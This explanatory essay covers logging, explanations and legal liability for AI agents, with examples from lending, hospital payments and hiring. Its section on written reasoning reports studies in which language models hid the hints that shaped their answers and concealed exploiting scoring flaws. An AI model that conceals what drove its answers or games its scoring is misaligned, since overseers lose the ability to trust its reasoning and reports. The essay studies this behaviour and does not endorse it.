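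Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for other high-risk systems such as emergency triage or credit scoring. The biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that a regulator cannot confirm from an ordinary log, six months later, that nobody has modified it. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or signatures, which can reveal such changes.

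Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

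Records kept for only six months may be gone before a dispute begins. The hospital group's auditor found the duplicate payment within weeks, but a supplier can often bring a claim years later. The group should therefore keep records for as long as people can challenge the action, as far as data-protection law allows.

The words "under their control" also leave a gap, because an agent may use a tool that another company runs, and the provider and deployer may both lack that company's log. The amended Act, on EUR-Lex, requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

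Technical standards may eventually specify the details. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from Europe's standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC, has chapters on which events to log and how to store and protect the records. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this draft nor a related international standard was final.

A log that satisfies a technical standard could still omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people and AI systems divide work, exercise oversight and correct misunderstandings. For example, a log may contain the accounts manager's click to approve but not the screen that led to it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly says that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It wants evidence of the named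 reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The Act's logging duties will take effect at the same time as its other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system. They do not cover the invoice agent, so the hospital group has to decide for itself what to record, subject to accounting and data-protection law.

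### Logs, audits and certificates

A log only lists events, so someone must compare them with the rules and other evidence to establish whether a payment was proper.

In an internal audit, the institution's own staff make that comparison. They should not run the agent or report to the person who does. The hospital group's internal auditor has easy access to the payment system and knows the business, but the group pays the auditor's salary and can keep the findings private.

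An independent auditor has no stake in the result, so a supplier or regulator has more reason to trust the audit, provided the auditor can see the evidence. Nian and colleagues cite research on auditors who lack the access and resources for a meaningful evaluation. An outside auditor who receives only the logs the group has selected may learn less than an internal one with full access. The contract should let the auditor choose the sample, compare it with the bank's records and report problems to the board without the finance director's permission.

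Public authorities can also order an examination. The EU's AI Office can require companies to keep documents about the AI systems it supervises and to explain those systems. It can also appoint independent auditors, who get access that a company might refuse to a customer.

A certificate states that an organisation or product met a set of requirements when an assessor examined it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's system for managing AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). A certificate under that standard would be evidence that the hospital group has suitable procedures, but it would not show that anyone followed them that day or that the agent paid the right invoice.

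Under the AI Act, certificates for high-risk products cover the product itself. The notified bodies that assess these products may work only on the types of system they are officially approved to assess, and the amended Act lists agentic AI under a code for emerging technologies. Even a careful assessment may go out of date when the vendor changes the model or connects another tool. Jenkins and colleagues want rules on when a change requires a new assessment and who can suspend the approval in the meantime.

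### The costs of keeping records

Detailed records can harm the people they are meant to protect. An audit trail for a medical agent may contain intimate information about patients, and Jenkins and colleagues warn that logging can become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered audit trails that give each role different access. Most hospital staff might see only the time of an action and the rules that applied, while an investigator could open the patient's details after an incident.

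The use of these records also affects employees. Knowing that the accounts manager had the approval screen open for 19 seconds helps an auditor judge the approval, but an employer could also use that figure to rank staff by speed. The group should restrict that information to audits, or it will pressure reviewers to approve payments without reading them.

Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing a patient's details from a record changes its hash, which breaks the chain. The software can avoid this by keeping the details in a separate file and putting only a hash of them in the chain. It should add a secret random value before calculating that hash, because someone could otherwise guess a patient's name and check whether it matched. The hospital can then delete both the details and the random value without breaking the chain.

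Legal privilege protects certain confidential communications between lawyers and clients from compulsory disclosure. If the hospital group's lawyers use an agent to prepare their case against the glove supplier, the agent's log may contain the lawyers' advice. Giving the whole log to an outside auditor could weaken that protection in some legal systems. The group can store the advice separately and let the auditor see only times, permissions and approvals. But sending ordinary payment records to a lawyer does not generally make them privileged.

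Video costs far more to store than text. If each of the group's 2,000 daily payments produced one megabyte of entries and documents, a year's records would occupy about 730 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Keeping a 100-megabyte screen recording of each payment would add another 73 terabytes a year. A still image of the approval screen would provide most of the same evidence at a much lower cost.

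Vendors may refuse to disclose their internal instructions or details of their models because competitors could use them. An auditor often doesn't need to know the model's inner workings but does need to know which version ran and whether the vendor changed it. Before buying the product, the hospital group should make sure the contract requires the vendor to provide that information. An independent auditor could inspect more sensitive material under a confidentiality agreement and report only the findings.

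A record can be too large for anyone to read. If each payment involves 40 steps, the agent produces 80,000 entries a day. At five seconds each, reading them would take 111 hours, longer than it would take to review every payment before it goes out. Software can check all 80,000 against precise rules, such as the approval limit, and an auditor can read a sample of complete runs. Nian and colleagues do not claim that software can check vaguer rules this way, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

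Jenkins and colleagues suggest that people may need AI to help them oversee large groups of interacting agents. If an AI system summarises a log, it should link each statement to the original entries so that the auditor can check it. Someone must also have the job of acting on what the software finds, since the warning emails at Knight Capital went largely unread.

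## Explanations for decisions nobody can trace in full

An audit trail can show when an agent refused a loan, which documents it had read and which checks it had passed, but the applicant may still not know why it refused. People who ask for an explanation may want to know what happened, what caused it, whether it was justified, or what they can do next. Good records establish what happened, but finding the cause usually takes experiments on the model. Judging whether the decision was justified requires a standard, such as a law or a lending policy. Advice on what to do next depends on which facts the person can change.

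| Who asks | What that person needs to know | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the vendor | Which part of the system went wrong | The agent used an out-of-date credit report because its search tool lists older files first. |
| Bank supervisor | Whether the bank's refusals follow the law and its own policy | Refusal and default rates for different groups of applicants, with the bank's reasons for its pass mark |
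| Patient whose scan an agent postponed | Whether it is safe to wait, and how to object | The hospital postponed scans for patients without warning signs. A doctor will reconsider today if the patient reports any. |
| Refused borrower | Whether the bank had the right facts, and what would change the result | The figures the bank used, its main reasons, and how to correct an error or reach a person |

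An engineer's explanation of a decision would mean little to a patient. A supervisor could read a flawless explanation of why a bank refused one person and still not know whether the bank refuses too many people of one sex or age.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's model gives her 540 points when she needs 600. She owes €18,000 and started her job eight months ago. The bank compares her with a typical successful applicant, who owes €6,000 and has been in the same job for five years.

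| Debts | Time in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | 5 years | 660 | Approved |
| €18,000 | 5 years | 620 | Approved |
| €6,000 | 8 months | 630 | Approved |
| €18,000 | 8 months | 540 | Refused |

The bank could explain the refusal in at least three ways:

- a feature-based reason: her debts lowered her score the most, followed by her short time in the job;
- a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to a different result: with debts of €10,000 or less, and everything else the same, the bank would have approved the loan;
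- a rule-based justification: the bank refuses anyone who scores below 600, because more than 8% of past borrowers below that mark failed to repay.

Each explanation is accurate, but the feature-based reason omits that neither problem alone would have caused the applicant's rejection. The counterfactual omits that she could also gain approval by staying in her job for about four years. The rule-based justification contains nothing about her, and she cannot tell from it whether the model scores people like her fairly.

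Suppose she had already repaid half of the €18,000, but the credit agency had not updated its file. With debts of €9,000 she would have scored just over 600, so the refusal was a mistake, even though all three explanations would still correctly describe what the bank did. The counterfactual would probably alert her to the error, since she knows that she owes less than €10,000. An explanation that only mentions "debts" might not alert her, so the bank should also give her the figure it used.

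None of the three explanations would reveal discrimination. If many women have short job records because they recently returned from caring for children, the model may refuse more women than men who would have repaid. The bank or its supervisor can find that out only by comparing groups of applicants.

### How explanation methods work

Feature attribution divides the difference between two scores among the features. The applicant scored 120 points less than the typical successful applicant. If the software changes the debts first, the score falls by 40 points, from 660 to 620. If it changes the job first and then the debts, the debts take off 90 points, from 630 to 540. A widely used method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, averages the effect over every possible order:

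Debts: (40 + 90) / 2 = 65 points

Time in job: (30 + 80) / 2 = 55 points

The two figures add up to 120, but they are easy to misread. A longer job record would have raised her score to 620. Someone who adds the 55 points back to 540 gets 595 and may wrongly conclude that a longer record would not have been enough.

Two features require only four scores, but twenty would require more than a million (2²⁰), so in practice the software estimates the averages from a sample. Some of the combinations it tries may not exist in real life, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The result also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Her debts of €18,000 might count in her favour if she is compared with a typical refused applicant. Attribution identifies what changed the model's score, which may not be what makes people default.

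To find a counterfactual, software searches for the smallest change that reverses the result. In this example, every €1,000 cut in debt adds 7.5 points, so the applicant needs to owe €8,000 less to gain the missing 60. She could also gain them by staying in her job for another 39 months. Whoever writes the search has to decide which of these changes is smaller and exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger. The counterfactual holds only for the model the bank used that day. If the bank updates the model while she is repaying the €8,000, it may refuse her again. A bank could avoid this by promising to honour the counterfactual for six months.

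An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the result. A scorecard, for example, adds a fixed number of points for each range of debt, income and time in a job. The applicant can add up the points herself, so the bank doesn't need separate software to explain the score. But a scorecard with 200 lines would be hard for anyone to follow, and a simple one may miss combinations of factors like the one that led to this applicant's rejection.

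All of these methods explain one score from a fixed set of inputs, but an agent also chooses which inputs to collect. If it never opened the letter confirming that the applicant had repaid half her debt, attribution would correctly identify her debts as the reason for the score but would not show that the agent had left the letter unread.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each piece of text becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can influence the answer. But the model can also answer without relying on them. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

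In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, and for many individual hints the rate was below 20%.

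*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which rewarding a model for correct answers made its reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models also failed to mention that they were exploiting flaws in how a task was scored. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

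*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026) tested whether twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. The models acknowledged the hint only in their reasoning, and not in the final answer that a user sees, in 55.4% of cases. They acknowledged it in neither place in 11.8%. Reading the reasoning as well as the final answer would therefore have reduced the share of missed hints from about two-thirds to about one in eight. This gives institutions a good reason to keep the full reasoning in their audit trails where the vendor provides it.

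That result looks much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies used different models, and the rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Training also seems to matter. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one kind of hint, the user's opinion. A bank can't tell from any of these figures how faithful a newer commercial model will be on loan applications.

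Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which models had taken an illogical shortcut without disclosing it. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate session to grade its own work, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed an error, and in 40 of the other 56 answers. The researchers took the first result as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. The second result makes that evidence weaker, because a grader that flags most answers will catch most errors even if it can't tell which answers contain them.

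A model's written reasoning is more reliable as an explanation when the model needs it to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies with this finding, and another in which models kept writing long after they had reached an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the same relationship by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they change what follows. If an error changes nothing, the model was probably not relying on that step.

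A bank's model will probably depend on the steps it writes when it works out a complicated repayment schedule. But it can mark an applicant down for living in a poor neighbourhood without writing any steps, so that unfair influence may never appear in its reasoning. The bank can test for it directly by changing only the applicant's postcode. It should run both versions many times, because the model's answers vary, and compare the refusal rates. This test works even if the model's explanation of its decision is inaccurate.

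### The right to an explanation in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It gives the people affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) establish when this right applies and what it requires.

The first was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

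The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the credit agency would have no duty to give one and the lender would generally not know how the agency calculated the score.

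A bank therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's restrictions just by having an employee sign each refusal. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends refusals to a loan officer who almost always agrees, although the ruling concerned a score from an outside company. Restricted decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person also has the right to human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

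The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but she was still trying to enforce that decision when the case reached the CJEU.

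An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the agency's answer. The CJEU ruled that the agency had to give her a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex its system was. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough.

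The ruling suggests that a national court could accept a counterfactual, meaning an explanation of how far a change in the customer's data would have altered the result. On that basis, the bank in the loan example might comply by telling the applicant about the €10,000 threshold and the data it used. Asking a language model to compose a plausible reason afterwards would not meet the requirement unless that reason matched the procedure the bank actually applied.

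A company can still protect trade secrets, but it cannot decide alone what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret.

### US rules on refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), the reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. By that standard, the rule-based justification in the loan example would not be enough by itself.

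The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives for an adverse credit decision to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The CFPB considers disclosing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

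The commentary also lets lenders choose how to rank the reasons. One acceptable method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and another uses the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for debts and 15 for time in a job. If people who only just passed average 45 and 35, debts are the larger shortfall, at 25 points against 20. If all applicants average 50 and 48, time in the job is the larger shortfall, at 33 points against 30. The two rankings would lead the applicant to work on different things.

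The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 addressed whether lenders could rely on the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons did not fit (CFPB, 2023). It withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and its commentary remain, so a lender still has to give the actual reasons, even if the sample form does not list them.

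The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main changes made to the regulation on 21 July 2026. None concerns reasons for refusal, but one removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even without intent to discriminate. If a model's use of job tenure leads it to refuse more women, a refused woman may receive an accurate reason but be unable to use Regulation B to challenge the policy for its effect on women.

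The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that term for what others call AI. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged. The framework says that opaque systems can make a result harder to explain.

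Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)). It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already requires lenders to give reasons, so the audits would add more than the guaranteed explanation. An auditor with access to the model could check whether "debts" was really the principal reason for a rejection, which an applicant cannot do.

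*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. Under these rules, the applicant with the out-of-date credit file would see the €18,000.

### Interpretable models or tested performance

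In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should not use models they cannot interpret for serious decisions. Rudin points out that a simplified explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model would be just as complex. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a false account, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is false. This objection is strongest against simplified copies of a model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because a bank can check how €10,000 of debt would change an applicant's score by entering that figure into the original model.

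Rudin also disputes that complex models are necessarily more accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful categories such as age or income. For example, one short list of rules predicts that a defendant will be arrested again if they have more than three previous offences, are a man aged 18 to 20, or are aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that some American courts have used.

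The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in the same year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He holds that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. They rely on trials that measure whether patients get better. A plausible explanation can do harm, since medicine has a long history of treatments that made sense in theory and failed in trials.

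The comparison with drugs works best for a system that does one stable task with a measurable outcome, such as finding fractures on X-rays. Even then, a hospital that accepts an unexplained system because of its results needs to keep measuring them. Doctors who prescribe lithium likewise measure its level in the patient's blood, because an effective dose is close to a toxic one.

A lithium tablet contains the same substance it did in the trial, but a vendor may replace an agent's model several times a year. By the rule of three, an institution that gets a new model every month would need 3,000 error-free cases every month to keep showing an error rate below 0.1%. It could accept a looser bound on the error rate or, if the vendor allows it, keep using the old version until it has tested the new one.

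Agents also receive kinds of tasks they were never tested on. When a drug is prescribed for a condition it was not approved for, a doctor has decided to do so. An agent that handles loan applications may receive its first one from a self-employed fisherman and process it like any other, without anyone deciding that it should. The evidence from testing applies to the agent's work only if an approval trigger sends unfamiliar cases to a person, and the trigger will miss some.

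A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans, whereas a drug trial follows both the patients who received the drug and those who did not. A lending model could therefore turn away thousands of reliable borrowers and still have an excellent record among those it accepted. To detect this, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants the model would have refused, and accept some losses.

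Good average performance also does not help a person contest a decision. Patients do not usually need to contest a drug's effects, but a refused borrower may have the wrong debts on file, and the law entitles her to a reason. Because most credit data are figures in a table, a lender should start with an interpretable model and move to an opaque one only if tests on its own applicants show a substantial gain in accuracy. The case for London's approach is stronger when a system has to read scans or free text, because simple rules work badly on those.

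A bank can have an agent collect the documents and a scorecard make the decision. The bank can then tell an applicant exactly how debts of €18,000 affected her score. But it cannot tell her from the scorecard why the agent entered €18,000 instead of €9,000, so it should show her that figure and let her correct it before the decision.

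## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant because of a debt she has already repaid, and she loses the home she was about to buy. An accurate explanation would not make up for the loss. She may want compensation and to know who is to blame. AI agents can make both harder to get, for different reasons.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. His premise is that a person is responsible for an action only if they had control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.

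With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has that control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

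A manual cannot specify how a machine will behave if the machine changes its behaviour after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and its engineers could not have removed every error, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that existing ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

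Unlike the lift, many of today's agents use models that stay fixed between updates. But the finance director in the invoice example still cannot know which payment will go wrong.

### Many hands and the nearest person

A responsibility gap could arise with only one person and one machine. The problem of many hands, which Bovens described within organisations, involves several people and can arise even when they all understand the machine perfectly. Suppose an agent prepares too high a dose for a patient with kidney disease, and the patient is injured. The developer had trained the model on few such patients, the vendor had put the warning about this on page 60 of the manual, the hospital had skipped its own test, and a doctor had approved the dose in ten seconds. Any of them might have prevented the injury, and each can blame the other three.

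The evidence may also be scattered, since several companies may hold the logs. Jenkins and colleagues call for models of responsibility that list what each party controls, what evidence would show its part in an incident, and when the duty to monitor, intervene or compensate passes to someone else. A hospital could write much of this into its contracts before using an agent.

When many people share responsibility, the blame may still land on one of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the person nearest the accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel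 light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and early accounts emphasised their mistakes.

Elish's cases show how the person nearest to a failure can be wrongly blamed, but they don't show how often this happens, and sometimes that person was careless. One way to judge whether someone was careless is to look at how other competent people perform in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment, about 86% of the testers failed to refuse a dangerous command. An employer who dismissed one of them for it would be punishing an error that most of their colleagues would also have made.

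### Replies to the gap

One reply is that responsibility lies with whoever made the earlier decision to use the machine. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can be responsible for harm done by autonomous weapons because they control whether that harm occurs. The same reasoning applies to a finance director who decides whether an AI agent pays invoices at all.

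Matthias anticipates part of this reply. Knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error by a particular lift, so Matthias thinks such statistics do not help decide who is responsible. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people blame a drunk driver for taking a risk even though the driver does not know whom the car will hit, or whether it will hit anyone. A finance director who knows that one payment in 200 goes wrong can likewise deserve blame for setting no limits. The reply is weaker for kinds of harm that nobody could have anticipated, or for a nurse whose employer decided to use the agent.

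Others deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that we hold people responsible through several flexible practices, which we can adapt to new technology. One can also accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but deny that this is new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. But unlike a sandstorm, an opaque agent is something a company chooses to use. If that choice excused the company, it would have a reason to prefer systems that nobody could explain.

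Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps: in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and "active responsibility", the duty to prevent harm. They reject both the view that these gaps are a false problem and the view that a new technical or legal tool would close them. Separating the gaps is useful because a remedy for one may leave the others open. If the law made the vendor compensate the injured patient automatically, the doctor might still be unable to explain the dose, and the fault might remain uncorrected.

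### How the law avoids asking what the model intended

A court that has to decide who pays can usually ignore the model's intentions. Four established routes allow this.

Negligence concerns the conduct of people and organisations. A court asks whether the hospital or vendor took reasonable care in choosing, testing and supervising the agent.

Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A similar rule for AI agents would make the deployer liable for their errors, but the traditional rule requires a wrong by a person. In law, an "agent" is likewise a person or company that acts on another's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument instead. The two approaches often lead to the same result, because a company that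 acts through an instrument is itself acting.

Product liability concerns the condition of the product, and contract law asks whether a party kept its promises.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where opacity makes this hard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the harm. | The claimant must show that a better test or check would have prevented this error, although the agent may behave differently on each run. |
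| Employer-like responsibility | Someone did wrong while doing the defendant's work. | There may be no human wrongdoer, and the claimant may not know whether software took part in the decision. |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused a kind of harm that the law covers. | One bad output may be a defect or a rare error in a reasonably safe product. The evidence is usually with the vendor. |
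| Contract | The other party made a promise and broke it, and this caused the loss. | A promise to pay only the supplier named on the invoice is easy to check. A promise to use "reasonable skill" raises the same problems as negligence. |

### The chatbot that misstated a fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that an AI system's opacity may matter little when the error is a false statement. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

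Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The customer, Moffatt, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and did not need to show how the software had produced it. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply with the decision, which does not bind other courts.

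Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. This leaves room for a dispute much like the one Matthias described, because a vendor can still say that no reasonable test would have revealed the error. A narrower Connecticut rule, in force since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

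### Mobley v. Workday

Air Canada was the deployer, while *Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a vendor whose customers use its software to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is African American, over forty and has anxiety and depression, alleges that the software discriminated on grounds of race, age and disability. He says he submitted more than 100 applications through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later.

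Workday argued that a software vendor falls outside the anti-discrimination statutes, which apply to employers and employment agencies. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate traditional hiring functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether software or a person carries them out. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had not adequately alleged that the company found candidates for employers.

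The judge also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that rejected everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers did not know this. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. If the vendor were not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. The court read the word "agent" in the statutes as closing that gap. Its reasoning depends on Mobley's allegation that Workday's software takes part in decisions, so the result might be different for a program that only applied an employer's own criteria.

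The 2024 order allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age-discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

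On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective action and to refuse permission for wider class claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that its customers' recruiters make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 applicants there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

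These are one side's arguments, but claimants do face a serious obstacle. A rejected applicant can't tell from the rejection email whether software ranked the application, while Moffatt could read the chatbot's false answer on the screen. To prove discrimination by software, applicants need records from the vendor and each employer.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU is changing its rules on access to such evidence, but only for some kinds of harm. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and Covington (2025), a law firm, notes that the directive covers software, including AI. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise while the product is under its control, such as those caused by its failure to supply a security update.

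Suppose the patient with kidney disease sues the vendor of the agent that prepared the dose. The patient must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. According to the law firm Reed Smith's guide *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), courts must also be able to require the evidence in an accessible and understandable form. The vendor could have to compile a readable account of its tests instead of handing over millions of log entries.

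Several presumptions may then help the patient:

- If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the agent obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, for example by preparing a hundred times the normal dose, the court can presume a defect.
- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court can presume that the defect caused it.
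- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. The patient must still show that whatever the court presumes is likely.

The vendor can try to rebut each of these presumptions. Opacity usually helps the defendant, but under the last presumption it can help the claimant. That presumption does not help a claimant who can say only that the system is complex and that something went wrong. The patient would need further evidence, such as records showing that other people with kidney disease also received excessive doses.

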